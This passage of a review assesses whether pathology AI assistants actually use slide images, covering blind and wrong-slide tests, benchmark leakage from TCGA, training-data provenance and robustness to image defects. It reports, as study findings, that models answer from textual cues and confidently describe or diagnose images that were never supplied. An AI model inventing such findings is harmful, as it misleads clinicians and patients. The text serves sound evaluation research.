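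SlideChat answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Substituting another patient's slide also made no measurable difference to accuracy, even for questions about grade and stage. Individual answers could still have changed, but if so, the slide made about as many wrong as it corrected.

To find the source of the accuracy, the group asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model underlying SlideChat, the same questions without slides. The untuned model scored 43.52%, barely more than the 40.7% from always picking the most common answer letter. SlideChat's training therefore added about 31 points that don't depend on the slide. These points probably come from regularities in its training questions, which also come from TCGA.

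WSI-LLaVA scored a few points lower when the slide was missing or wrong. The drop was statistically significant, so the model uses some information from the slide, but it keeps most of its score without the right one.

Both assistants did worse when the same options appeared under different letters. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, SlideChat fell below the 40.7% baseline because it kept choosing one of the remaining wrong diagnoses. A laboratory would face the same problem whenever a patient's disease is not on the list of options.

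These results cover two assistants and one set of questions, but they are hard to dismiss because the experiment used the developers' own models and questions similar to the models' training data.

### PathBind: general models and pathology models

Models that receive a single picture depend on it more. In their July 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues at Sichuan University also ran the five question sets without the images. On this test, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 53.5% and GPT-5.4 46.9%, compared with 32.2% for random guessing. Including the images raised these averages by 22.5 and 21.2 points, respectively.

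The same study compared four models tuned on pathology or medical data with the general models their developers started from. All figures are averages over the five sets.

| General model → tuned model | Blind accuracy, % | Gain from the image, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Patho-R1-7B | 34.4 → 43.8 | 12.6 → 11.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B → Quilt-LLaVA | 32.1 → 39.7 | 9.2 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B → HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 35.1 → 40.4 | 11.5 → 9.8 |
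| LLaVA-1.5-13B → PathGen-LLaVA | 33.9 → 48.0 | 8.9 → 9.8 |

Tuning raised blind accuracy in all four pairs, and in three of them it reduced the gain from adding the image. On PathMMU's small test set, for example, adding the image raised Patho-R1-7B's accuracy by 15.3 points and its parent's by 21.1, even though Patho-R1-7B was the more accurate of the two with the image, by 11.5 points.

This comparison is a little unfair to the tuned models, because a model that scores higher without the image has fewer questions left on which the image could help. Patho-R1-7B already scores 47.8% without the image on that test. Adding the image closed 29% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, about the same as the 30% for its parent. On the five-set average of this measure, Quilt-LLaVA still gained less than its parent (11% against 14%), while PathGen-LLaVA gained more than its parent. Pathology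 tuning seems to have taught these models a lot of pathology text but changed their use of images much less.

Replacing the image gives a stricter answer than removing it. These are scores on PathMMU's small test set, in per cent:

| Model | Right image | Blank image | Random image from the same part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.1 | 47.8 | 44.6 |
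| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.6 | 9.0 | 34.2 |

PathGen-LLaVA scored 11.2 points higher with the correct image than with a blank one, and 6.0 points higher with a random pathology image. About half of its apparent gain from the correct image therefore didn't depend on the image being the patient's own. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9.0% on blank images, far below random guessing, presumably because it declined to answer or didn't follow the required format. A very low score on blank images is therefore poor evidence that a model uses real ones.

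The group also tested the models on increasingly blurred images. Several models' scores stayed fairly stable under moderate or even strong blur, which suggests that these models make little use of fine detail such as the texture of nuclei. This is weaker evidence than the image swaps provide, because blur leaves the broad layout of the tissue visible, and some questions can be answered from the layout alone.

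The Sichuan group tried to remove the questions that don't need an image from a set of 13,139. They first removed those that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly from the text, then those that at least three of five other language models got right. Pathologists picked 1,500 of the remaining 6,356, and the group added the 600 teaching-atlas questions mentioned earlier. The resulting benchmark, PathBind, depends more on images, and PathGen-LLaVA's gain from seeing them rose from 9.8 to 16.9 points. But Gemini-3-Pro still averaged 54.2% without the images, compared with 25% for guessing.

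Asadi and colleagues filter more strictly, removing every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter seems more likely to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, so the score on the remaining questions is useful only for ranking the models, as Asadi and colleagues recommend, and not for estimating how well they interpret images.

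### What attention maps can show

Developers often present a heatmap of a model's attention as evidence that the model used the right part of an image. Attention is the weight the model gives to each part of the input while it processes a word. These heatmaps are easy to produce and often look convincing.

For PathBind, Zhang and colleagues gave ten models the name of a structure and compared the fifth of the picture each model attended to most with a box marking that structure. In the main set of 380 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most-attended fifth covered 71.6% of the boxed area on average. A random fifth would cover about 20%, so the attention map carries information, but it also covered a lot of irrelevant tissue. The overlap score, the shared area divided by the combined area, was 23.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17.4% for Patho-R1-7B.

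Low overlap partly follows from the method, since a typical box fills only about 5% of the picture. But shrinking the map to the top 5% did not help, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored about 21% across the whole set. In a related analysis, every model spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, and most models' maps looked much the same whichever structure the prompt named. Zhang and colleagues caution that attention spreads out naturally in these networks, so a diffuse map alone does not prove that a model ignored the evidence.

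A more direct test is to hide part of the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this on chest X-rays. They covered one patch at a time, up to 256 per image, and recorded how far each covered patch shifted the model's preference between answers. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on that preference was −0.10 on one set of X-rays and +0.06 on another. Both are close to zero, so the attention heatmap gives almost no information about which regions mattered. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, at +0.14, but gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a positive correlation doesn't show that a model's answers depend on the image.

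Slide models have problems similar to those of X-ray models. Attention-based slide classifiers pass the weighted features through further non-linear steps, so patches with low attention can still contribute a lot to the result (*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, 2025). Rai (2026) notes in *CPathOGen* that even knowing where a model focuses doesn't reveal which tissue feature influenced it, and proposes changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect.

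An attention map that highlights empty glass is a good reason to investigate. Even if the map highlights the tumour, the model might have given the same answer without the slide.

### A blank image, a slide and a marked tumour

A whole-slide model might fail to use a slide simply because it misses a tiny tumour. To rule out this explanation, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Virginia asked 17 models about metastases on the 129 test slides of CAMELYON16, first with a blank image, then with the whole slide, and then with the lesion an expert had marked.

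Accuracy should rise at each step, but for most models it barely changed, and many gave the same answer in all three conditions. On this set, always answering "no tumour" scores 62% and always answering "tumour" scores 38%. The result with the lesion marked matters most, because if a model still misses the tumour, better searching won't fix the problem.

### CleanSlide and evidence-weighted accuracy

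The same group then built CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 TCGA slides. No patient or hospital appears in both the training and test sets. A language model rewrote 25,496 questions in which the correct option was the longest and 12,534 in which the question hinted at the answer. The correct option is now the longest in 25% of questions, about what chance would give.

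Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, still answers 41% of the questions correctly. The group kept these questions and reports a blind score next to each accuracy. It combines the two in a measure called evidence-weighted accuracy:

EWA = accuracy with image × (accuracy with image − blind accuracy) / (1 − blind accuracy)

EWA is set to zero if the image lowers accuracy. If a model scores 60% with the image and 45% without it, the image adds 15 percentage points out of a possible 55, or about 27% of the possible gain. Multiplying that fraction by the accuracy with the image gives 0.60 × (0.15 / 0.55), or about 0.16. Including accuracy in the formula means a model can't get a high score by being poor without the image and only slightly less poor with it.

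The group calculates EWA on 13,717 harder test questions, which three general-purpose models failed to answer from the text. In this table EWA is multiplied by 100:

| Model | With slide, % | Blind, % | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-LLaVA | 31.9 | 31.5 | 0.2 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 41.7 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| WSI-LLaVA | 46.6 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| SlideChat | 44.7 | 41.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
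| SlideChat, retrained on CleanSlide | 62.7 | 56.1 | 9.4 |
| PairSlide | 67.4 | 57.8 | 15.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B has the best EWA of any previously published model in the comparison only because its blind score is low by construction. The group used it and two other models to select the questions. With the slide, it scores 22.1%, less than random guessing.

CleanSlide takes some of its questions from older sets. Pathologists reviewed a sample of these against the slides and confirmed the answer marked correct for an estimated 86%. They judged that about 82% can't be answered without the slide.

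### Training on pairs of slides

EWA shows that an image helped, but not which part of it. A model could answer better by recognizing a hospital's staining style if that hospital treats more advanced cancers. CleanSlide therefore also contains pairs of slides from two patients with the same cancer type, treated at the same hospital, whose reports give opposite findings. For example, one patient's breast cancer might have necrosis and the other's might not. The model gets the same question about both slides, so it can only tell them apart by the tissue.

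Zhang and colleagues use such pairs to train their own model, PairSlide, with a method called Pair-DPO. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. Let r(y, x) be the log-probability that the model gives answer y on slide x, minus the same quantity before this stage of training. If answer A is right for slide A and answer B for slide B, the loss for the pair is

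loss = ½ f(r(A, slide A) − r(A, slide B)) + ½ f(r(B, slide B) − r(B, slide A))

with f(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which shrinks as u grows. Suppose the model merely learns that necrosis is common and raises r for "present" by 1 on both slides. The difference inside f is still 0, and f stays at 0.69. If r rises by 1 only on the slide that has necrosis, f drops to 0.31. The model can lower this loss only by responding to something that differs between the two slides.

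The pair loss brought a modest gain. With the same number of training steps, EWA was 12.6 without the pair loss and 15.3 with it, but the margins of error overlap. When the model gave different answers to the two slides, the change went in the right direction 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% without the pair loss and 50% by chance. The clearest improvement was in sensitivity, which measures how far the answer probabilities move between the two slides on a scale from 0 to 2. It rose from 0.084 to 0.108, which is still very little movement. Some of this lack of movement is unavoidable, because a report describes the whole specimen and the necrosis may be on a different slide.

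The group's headline comparison, 15.3 for PairSlide against 2.8 for SlideChat, overstates the method's benefit, because PairSlide had already reached 12.7 after ordinary training on CleanSlide's questions, before it saw any pairs. On two outside collections, seeing the slide raised PairSlide's accuracy from 42.4% to 57.6% (CPTAC, 240 questions) and from 49.4% to 59.0% (BCNB, 7,274 questions). It therefore uses slides from other sources, although a rival model, EAGLE, had a higher EWA on BCNB.

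### Is prior knowledge cheating?

A model that ignored disease frequencies would make worse diagnoses. Pathologists routinely use their knowledge of which tumours are common at a given age and site to interpret ambiguous tissue. Zhang and colleagues make this argument, which is why they measure blind accuracy instead of deleting every question that a text-only model can answer.

The argument covers only part of a blind score. Knowing how common a tumour is also helps in the clinic, but a habit of choosing the longest option doesn't, because real cases don't come with options. SlideChat's extra 31 points over its untuned language model could come from a mixture of both, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

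Even legitimate prior knowledge is of limited use to a pathologist who already has it. If 80% of tumours of a certain type show necrosis, a model that always reports necrosis is right 80% of the time and wrong for every patient without it. The pathologist learns nothing from that answer, and if she treats it as independent support for her own judgement, she counts the same frequency twice. When a model is used for a second check or a draft report, the useful part of its output is the part that depends on the slide.

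### When there are no options to choose from

Nearly all of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but contain cues that a real case lacks. Free-text answers could depend more on the slide, or less. In one of the few suggestive results, from the HistoGPT study, a text-only model reached about two-thirds of HistoGPT's keyword score. Developers of report-writing models could repeat the wrong-slide test by generating a report from another patient's slide and checking how much the score falls.

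More is known about how models respond when there is no slide at all. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, open questions about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The group also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a pathology slide that did not exist. It sometimes answered "normal" or noted that there was no image, but it diagnosed disease more often. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a plausible report of cancer.

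Training can reduce how often models answer without evidence from the image. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question four times: with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to the last three, the invalid inputs, was to decline. They trained ten base models on material from ten fields, including pathology. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the invalid inputs as if the evidence were there, and afterwards 3% to 18%. But the trained models also declined some valid inputs, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of a single model.

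The trained models no longer described blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind. The equivalent in a pathology laboratory would be another patient's biopsy. Ordinary software can detect an empty file, but a swapped slide looks the same as a correctly assigned one.

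## Where do the training and test data come from?

The two main public sources of pathology images with text are the web, which has single pictures with captions, and The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which has whole slides with reports. Most public tests draw on the same sources, so a test may contain pictures or patients from a model's training data. Nobody can count how often this happens with web pictures, because they have no patient identifiers. TCGA slides are labeled by patient, and in one pairing of a training set with a test set, every test patient also appears in the training data.

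### Textbooks, tweets and teaching videos

In *Multiple Instance Captioning*, Gamper and Rajpoot (2021) built ARCH, an early collection of captioned tissue images, largely by hand. They extracted 25,028 figures from 12,676 articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and kept the 8,617 that included a tissue image. They took another 3,199 from ten textbooks. They trimmed the article captions to the text about the tissue and left out images with too much writing on them. ARCH has 15,164 images but 11,816 captions, because about one caption in six covers several images.

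OpenPath, the dataset used to train the contrastive model PLIP, comes mostly from Twitter. Stanford HAI's *AI Researchers Tap into Medical Twitter To Create Powerful New Analysis Tool* (2023) describes how pathologists post puzzling images there and colleagues reply with a diagnosis. According to Stanford's Scope blog, the team searched for 32 hashtags in English tweets from 2006 to 2022. They kept the replies with the most likes and dropped those with question marks, which suggest doubt. Dark Daily reports that the final dataset contains 116,504 image-text pairs from posts, 59,869 from replies and 32,041 from elsewhere on the web. More than a quarter of the text therefore comes from popular replies, and popularity is some evidence that a diagnosis is right, but much weaker evidence than a panel's verdict.

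*Quilt-1M* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the three. Most of it comes from 4,504 YouTube videos in which a pathologist moves around a slide and talks about it. Software found tissue pictures, preferably where the view held still, and the speech-recognition program Whisper transcribed the narration. GPT-3.5 then corrected medical terms and extracted the medical statements. The software paired a picture with a statement if the statement's keywords came up in the narration at about the time the picture was on screen. This produced 802,144 pairs, to which the researchers added 133,511 from Twitter, 59,371 from PubMed and 22,682 from LAION, a huge collection of captioned images scraped from the web.

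Some of these collections overlap or share sources. Quilt-1M includes tweets from OpenPath's list and, like ARCH, takes articles from PubMed. The survey *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024) lists both Quilt-1M and OpenPath among the materials for PathMMU, the benchmark behind many of the scores reported earlier. A model trained on Quilt-1M may therefore have trained on some of PathMMU's pictures. This doesn't guarantee a high score, since Quilt-LLaVA, which was trained on Quilt-1M, did poorly on PathMMU.

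Developers can remove some of the overlap if they know the sources. *Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pretraining for Computational Pathology* (2024) describes a model trained on Quilt-1M without its PubMed part, because the developers planned to test on the PubMed part of ARCH. This fix is crude, but it's hard to do better without picture-level identifiers.

### TCGA and hospital archives

TCGA is the main source of whole slides. According to the July 2026 leakage audit by Zhang and colleagues, no comparable public source combines diagnostic-quality slides, matching reports and permission to redistribute both.

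Many image encoders were trained on private archives. *A New Era in Computational Pathology* lists 100,426 slides for UNI, mainly from two Boston hospitals, and 171,189 for Prov-GigaPath, from 28 cancer centres in one US health system. Outsiders can't inspect these archives. Two other encoders, Phikon and CTransPath, were trained on the public Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), so TCGA slides are not unseen data for any assistant built on either encoder, even if its question-and-answer training used none.

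HISTAI is a newer open archive of 112,801 slides from more than 47,000 cases. *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* reports that the developers of ANTONI-α could use only 24,259 of these cases. The excluded cases included all those with more than one image file, because a single report for several slides doesn't identify which slide shows which finding.

| Source | Where the diagnosis comes from | Link to a patient | Scanner | Terms |
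|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | Caption in an article or textbook | None | Not recorded | Vary by publisher |
| OpenPath | Post or popular reply | None | Not recorded | Public posts, anonymised |
| Quilt-1M videos | Narrator's speech | None | Not recorded; software estimated the magnification | Public videos, used as "fair use" |
| TCGA | Hospital's report | Patient and site codes | Varies by site | De-identified, free to redistribute |
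| HISTAI | Hospital's report | Case records, most with demographics | Magnification known | Open |
| Private archives | Hospital's records | Known to the hospital | Known to the hospital | Not public |

### Screenshots, misheard words and machine-written text

In *Model-based Cleaning of the QUILT-1M Pathology Dataset for Text-Conditional Image Synthesis*, Aubreville, Ganz and colleagues (2024) checked a random 1% of Quilt-1M's images (6,532) by eye and found at least one impurity in 78% of them. Parts of a computer desktop or slide viewer appeared in 36%, buttons in 32%, text or a logo in 26%, the narrator or another person in 20% and arrows or other annotations in 11%. Another 6% were of poor quality. Text is probably the worst of these for a diagnostic model, because the model can learn to rely on a diagnosis written on the image instead of the tissue.

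The group trained a classifier to find such images, and it was right on 92.7% of held-out examples. They then removed the half of the pairs whose images and captions matched least well according to CONCH. This kind of cleaning shrinks *Quilt-1M* a lot. *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation* (2025) used a cleaned subset of 232,039 of its 1,017,708 pairs.

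Aubreville and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering on a model that generates tissue images from text. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On one set of real images, the distance fell from 247 to 214 when they removed the screenshots, and to 147 when they also applied the matching filter. The matching filter therefore reduced the distance more, but this is weak evidence about diagnosis. Because the filter relies on CONCH, it may also throw out unusual appearances of a disease that CONCH doesn't recognise.

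Evidence on data cleaning is scarcer for diagnostic models. For *Knowledge-enhanced Pretraining for Vision-language Pathology Foundation Model on Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) cleaned OpenPath and Quilt-1M and regrouped them into 143,000 sets of images and captions about related diseases. Their model, KEEP, outperformed several other models. In their experiments, adding structured disease knowledge improved results by about 7%, but this doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning.

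Even a clean image can have a caption that describes things the image doesn't show. For example, one sample caption from Ikezogwo and colleagues gives a patient's age and mentions an earlier biopsy, neither of which is visible in the tissue. Training on pairs like this rewards a model for stating things without visual evidence, which may contribute to the behavior described in the previous section.

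Transcribing the narration also introduces errors. Whisper sometimes turned "serous carcinoma", a type of cancer, into "serious carcinoma", which a spell-checker accepts. GPT-3.5 supplied an accepted correction for 57.9% of the medical terms that software flagged as misspelled. Ikezogwo and colleagues also report an error rate of 0.79% of all words, but this counts only the words that the software replaced and omits errors that nobody caught, so the true rate is higher.

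Language models write much of the newer training text. *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) reports that ChatGPT used image captions to write the descriptions and conversations in PathInstruct, which has 180,000 training examples. *Patho-R1* reports that a text-only model writing this kind of text tended to refer to "the description" when it should have referred to the image. The translation model used for *Patho-R1* also left some rare Chinese pathology terms untranslated.

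For ANTONI-α, Gemma 3 generated over 1.1 million training examples from HISTAI reports, then checked their quality and rejected 1.1% of them. A model is likely to miss the kinds of errors it makes itself, so I would not treat 1.1% as the error rate.

Pathologists rejected far more machine-generated text than a model did when checking its own. *CPathAgent* (2025) reports that three pathologists accepted 1,688 of 2,200 machine-generated questions about large tissue regions and rejected the other 23%. The two checks used different material and criteria, but the gap is large enough that the model's check seems lenient.

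### Errors in the test questions

Test questions come from the same sources as the training data and share some of its faults. *PathOPEN* (2026) introduces a new question set and compares it with an older one, PathVQA. Pathologists could not score 17 of 50 yes/no questions (34%) from a filtered version of PathVQA, compared with none of 230 from PathOPEN. With only 50 questions, the true share could be from about 22% to 48%. Only one pathologist rated each question, and PathOPEN's own developers made the comparison.

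Zhang and colleagues had two pathologists review candidate questions for PathBind and exclude images with too little information, questions that didn't fit their image, and images with the answer printed on them.

Questions about whole slides seem to be better written. The pathologists who reviewed the older questions in CleanSlide found no broken wording. Zhang and colleagues report that the main weakness was a small group of questions about stage, molecular subtype and treatment. The answers depend on clinical information that the slide doesn't contain.

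### Three ways for a slide to leak

The July 2026 audit covers eight training sets and four tests, all with TCGA slides. It relies on TCGA's barcodes, which name the site that supplied the tissue, then the patient, then the slide. Data leakage can happen at each of these levels:

- **Slide.** The same slide is in the training and test data.
- **Patient.** The test slide is new, but another slide from the same patient is in the training data. The two share a tumour and often a staining batch.
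- **Institution.** The patient is new, but the training data include other patients from the same site, with the same site signature.

The audit counts the first two together as patient leakage. Its overlap formula is

patient overlap = |C_test ∩ C_train| / |C_test|

where C_test and C_train are the sets of patients in the test and training data. If a test has 200 patients and 150 of them are also in the training data, the overlap is 75%. The formula for institutions is the same, with sites in place of patients.

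These are the patient overlaps for three of the training sets, in per cent:

| Training set | SlideBench questions | SlideBench captions | WSI-VQA test | WSI-Bench test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench, training part | 92.3 | 90.2 | 100 | 83.1 |
| PathGen-1.6M | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 70.8 |
| SlideInstruction+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit's headline range of 92.3% to 100% leaves out the lower figures in this table, though 70.8% is still bad. In WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients also appear in the training set, so its developers evidently did not split the data by patient.

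WSI-VQA's training and test sets have no patients in common, but their institution overlap is 100%, so every test patient comes from a site that also supplied training slides. SlideInstruction+ comes closest to separating training and test institutions, with an overlap of 10% to 11% on three of the tests.

### Recovering the patient and the site from the image

Having the same patients in the training and test data matters more if a model can recognise them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on features that two encoders, CONCH and TITAN, extracted from the same 6,756 slides. They trained a linear classifier to identify patients who had several slides from the features of a single slide. It was right 14.0% of the time with CONCH and 20.3% with TITAN. Those rates are 45 and 65 times what guessing would give, which implies a choice among roughly 320 patients.

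The site was easier to recover. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. AUROC is the probability of ranking a slide from the right site above one from another site, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Slides from the same site also had more similar features than slides from different sites, and slides from the same patient were more similar still. Disease probably explains part of this similarity. A TCGA site code stands for one hospital and one type of cancer, so two slides with the same code usually show the same cancer, and a classifier can narrow down the site by recognising the organ. A hospital that supplied two types of cancer also counts as two sites, so the overlap figures for institutions may be too low.

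### Does the overlap raise scores?

Zhang and colleagues point out that the highest published scores come from models with heavy patient overlap between training and test data, but the pattern is not very consistent. On the SlideBench questions, MLLM-HWSI scored 89.6% and WSI-LLaVA 82.5%, both with 92.3% overlap. However, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% overlap.

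A comparison within one test is more informative. The group ran WSI-LLaVA on the SlideBench questions and compared patients who were in the model's training data with patients who were not. The 95% margins of error below are based on the number of items.

| Subset | Seen patients, % (items) | Unseen patients, % (items) | Gap, points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8 (78) | 64.3 (14) | +7.5 | ±27 |
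| Endometrial cancer | 67.4 (190) | 61.1 (36) | +6.3 | ±17 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9 (325) | 62.1 (58) | +3.8 | ±14 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8 (233) | 61.4 (44) | +3.4 | ±16 |

WSI-LLaVA scored 3 to 8 points higher on patients who were in its training data than on those who weren't in all four subsets, but the margin of error was much larger than the gap in each. On the microscopy questions, one more correct answer about a patient outside the training data would have reduced the gap from 7.5 points to 0.4.

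Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap between seen and unseen patients is uncertain, and rely on its consistent direction across four subsets. They describe the subsets as independent, but the third contains the second. Subtracting the second from the third leaves only the colon cancer items, of which about 86 of 135 were correct for seen patients and 14 of 22 for unseen patients. Both are 64%, so the gap in the combined group comes entirely from endometrial cancer.

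The audit therefore shows that the overlap exists, but only suggests that it raises WSI-LLaVA's score. A model that keeps most of its accuracy without the right slide can't gain much from recognising one, so a small effect would be unsurprising. Models that depend more on the image could gain more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on image-only models in which putting patches from the same patient in both the training and test sets raised accuracy by up to 41 points.

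The audit also misses some leakage. It covers only the assistants' training on questions and answers, so it excludes the encoders' training data, and it can't detect slides that no longer have barcodes.

### Consent and licences

A pathologist who posts an image or video agrees to the platform's terms, but the patient whose tissue it shows has no part in that agreement. Ikezogwo and colleagues held no formal ethics review for Quilt-1M because they did not consider it research on human subjects. They believed their use of the videos was "fair use", an exception in US copyright law, and planned to release links instead of the videos. An owner can then withdraw a video by deleting it, but this does not affect models already trained on it.

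The licence terms are also inconsistent. The group planned to release the captions and other derived data under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. But the access terms for *Quilt LLaVA Pretrain*, a dataset derived from the same material, forbid commercial use, clinical use and redistribution. It is a legal question whether these restrictions also cover a model trained on the data, and a hospital should raise it with the vendor before buying.

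Software can still link a de-identified TCGA slide to another slide from the same patient, as the audit's 20.3% figure shows. Someone would still need a named slide from that patient to identify them, but hospitals have such slides.

### Who is missing?

Nobody can determine the mix of patients in the web collections. Quilt-1M has no explicit labels for groups such as age or gender, according to its datasheet. Ikezogwo and colleagues used only English-language videos, many of them by narrators at Western institutions, and warn that their model may do worse for other populations. OpenPath also drew on English tweets. HISTAI-Instruct, the training set for ANTONI-α, comes in seven languages, but six of the versions are translations of the same cases and add no patients.

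TCGA records age and race. Its patients are mostly white and mostly from the United States, and the project studied adult cancers. Published tests also include almost no children. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 51 pathology vision-language models and found that only KEEP's developers had tested their model on childhood tumours, using 816 slides from one hospital.

The range of diseases is narrow too. The TCGA classification test described earlier has 32 cancer types, while the disease list that Zhou and colleagues compiled for KEEP has 11,454 entries. Inflammation, infection and other non-cancerous conditions make up a large part of a pathologist's work, but a collection of tumours does not cover them. HISTAI has a broader mix, but 281 of the 317 cases (89%) in ANTONI-α's test set are from skin, breast or colon, so an average score on that set is almost no evidence of how well the model reads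 kidney biopsies.

### A provenance record

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers disclose every dataset used at each stage of training, the patient and institution overlap with each test, and separate scores for seen and unseen patients. A hospital buying a model could ask for these and a little more:

| Entry | What the developer should supply |
|---|---|
| Sources | Every dataset for the encoder, the language model and the final tuning, with numbers of patients, slides and sites |
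| Dates | When the laboratories made and scanned the slides, and when data collection for training ended |
| Scanners | Makes, models and magnifications, with the number of slides from each |
| Labelling | Who or what wrote each label or caption, who checked it, and the error rate in a sample reviewed by pathologists |
| Patients | Counts by country, ancestry, age, sex and diagnosis, including the number unknown |
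| Permissions | Basis for using patients' data, copyright terms, and any ban on commercial or clinical use |
| Overlap | Shared slides, patients and sites for each reported test, with scores for seen and unseen patients |

Quilt-1M doesn't include scanner or patient details for its images, so developers who train a model on it can't fill in those parts of a training data record. Entering "unknown" is still useful, because the hospital then knows which patient groups and scanners it has to test for itself.

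Some developers will refuse to disclose where their training data came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking a closed encoder by testing whether its features reveal the patient or site, but the result is hard to interpret because an encoder can pick up a staining style that wasn't in its training data. A simpler safeguard is to test the model on slides that the hospital made after the training data were collected and has never shared. These slides can't have been in the training data, even if the developer doesn't disclose its sources.

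## How much accuracy is lost on poor-quality images?

In the main experiment on this question, three contrastive pathology models lost 16 to 24 percentage points of accuracy on average when researchers artificially damaged the images. Some of the damage was worse than a laboratory would accept, but even a slight change in stain colour lowered one model's accuracy by 14 points. There is less evidence on real defects, and it comes mostly from image-only models, but it also shows errors, often with no warning in the model's output.

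### Common defects

Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) ran defect-detection software on all 544 biopsy slides from one day's work at a private laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal (*GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*). The software marked at least one defective pixel on 97.1% of the slides, but the median slide had defects on only 1.46% of its tissue.

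| Defect | Usual cause | Slides affected, % | Average share of tissue, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark spots | Dust, scratches or debris on the glass | 94.5 | 1.89 |
| Poor focus | Scanner error, or a slice that is too thick | 40.4 | 1.18 |
| Folds | Cutting the slice and laying it on the glass | 59.2 | 0.84 |
| Air bubbles and glass edges | Fitting the cover glass | 59.0 | 0.30 |
| Pen marks | Notes for teaching or further tests | 0 (83.5 flagged in error) | 0 (0.48 flagged in error) |
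| Uneven or unusual stain | Reagents, timing, fixation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Heavy compression | File settings on the scanner | Not measured | Not measured |

The pen-mark figures count false positives. This laboratory scans its slides before pathologists can write on them, and in some cases the software had labelled burnt tissue edges or surgical ink as pen.

Slides from other laboratories may have more defects. Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024), who introduced GrandQC, compared slides from 19 pathology departments and found large differences between and within departments. They also found that defects cover 2% to 10% of the slide area in TCGA, so models trained on that collection have been exposed to some.

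### Histopath-C

To measure what defects do to a model, it helps to have the same image with and without them. Noori, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Histopath-C*, took existing sets of labelled patches and damaged each patch in ten ways, which fall into five groups:

- Staining: a light or a heavy change in the stain colours.
- Contamination: dust (dark smudges and hairlines) or an air bubble (a blurred circle with bright highlights).
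- Blur: poor focus, or movement during the scan.
- Noise: random changes to every pixel (Gaussian noise), or the graininess of an image taken in very little light (shot noise).
- Illumination: altered brightness or contrast.

The stain change is the most carefully modelled. Software splits the colour of each pixel into the contributions of three dyes: haematoxylin, eosin and DAB. It expresses each contribution as an optical density, which is higher where the dye absorbs more light. It then changes each density separately:

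new density = α × old density + β

Here α is a random number between 1 − θ and 1 + θ, and β is a random number between −θ and θ. The severity θ is 0.05 for the light version and 0.2 for the heavy one. In the heavy version, if α is 1.2 and β is 0.1, a pixel with a density of 0.8 changes to 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.06, about a third higher. In the light version, the same pixel can reach at most 1.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.89.

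The multiplier simulates too much or too little stain, and the shift simulates changes in how the tissue absorbs the dye. The dyes vary independently, so the blue can deepen while the pink fades, as happens in real laboratories. H&E slides don't contain DAB, a brown dye, so changing it may add tints that real H&E slides don't have.

Noori and colleagues tested three contrastive models: CONCH, PathGen and Quilt. (The last two are separate models from the assistants PathGen-LLaVA and Quilt-LLaVA.) These are their average accuracies over eight test sets, one of which combines two of the others:

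| Model | Clean, % | Damaged, % | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt | 66.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| PathGen | 69.3 | 48.7 | 20.6 |
| CONCH | 67.7 | 43.6 | 24.1 |

High accuracy on clean images did not ensure high accuracy on damaged ones. On the combined set of lung and colon patches, CONCH was the most accurate of the three models on clean images (86.6%) and the least accurate on damaged ones (51.2%). A small loss is not always a good sign. On MHIST, a two-option test of bowel polyps, the models lost only 2 to 5 points, but their accuracy on clean images was 57% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

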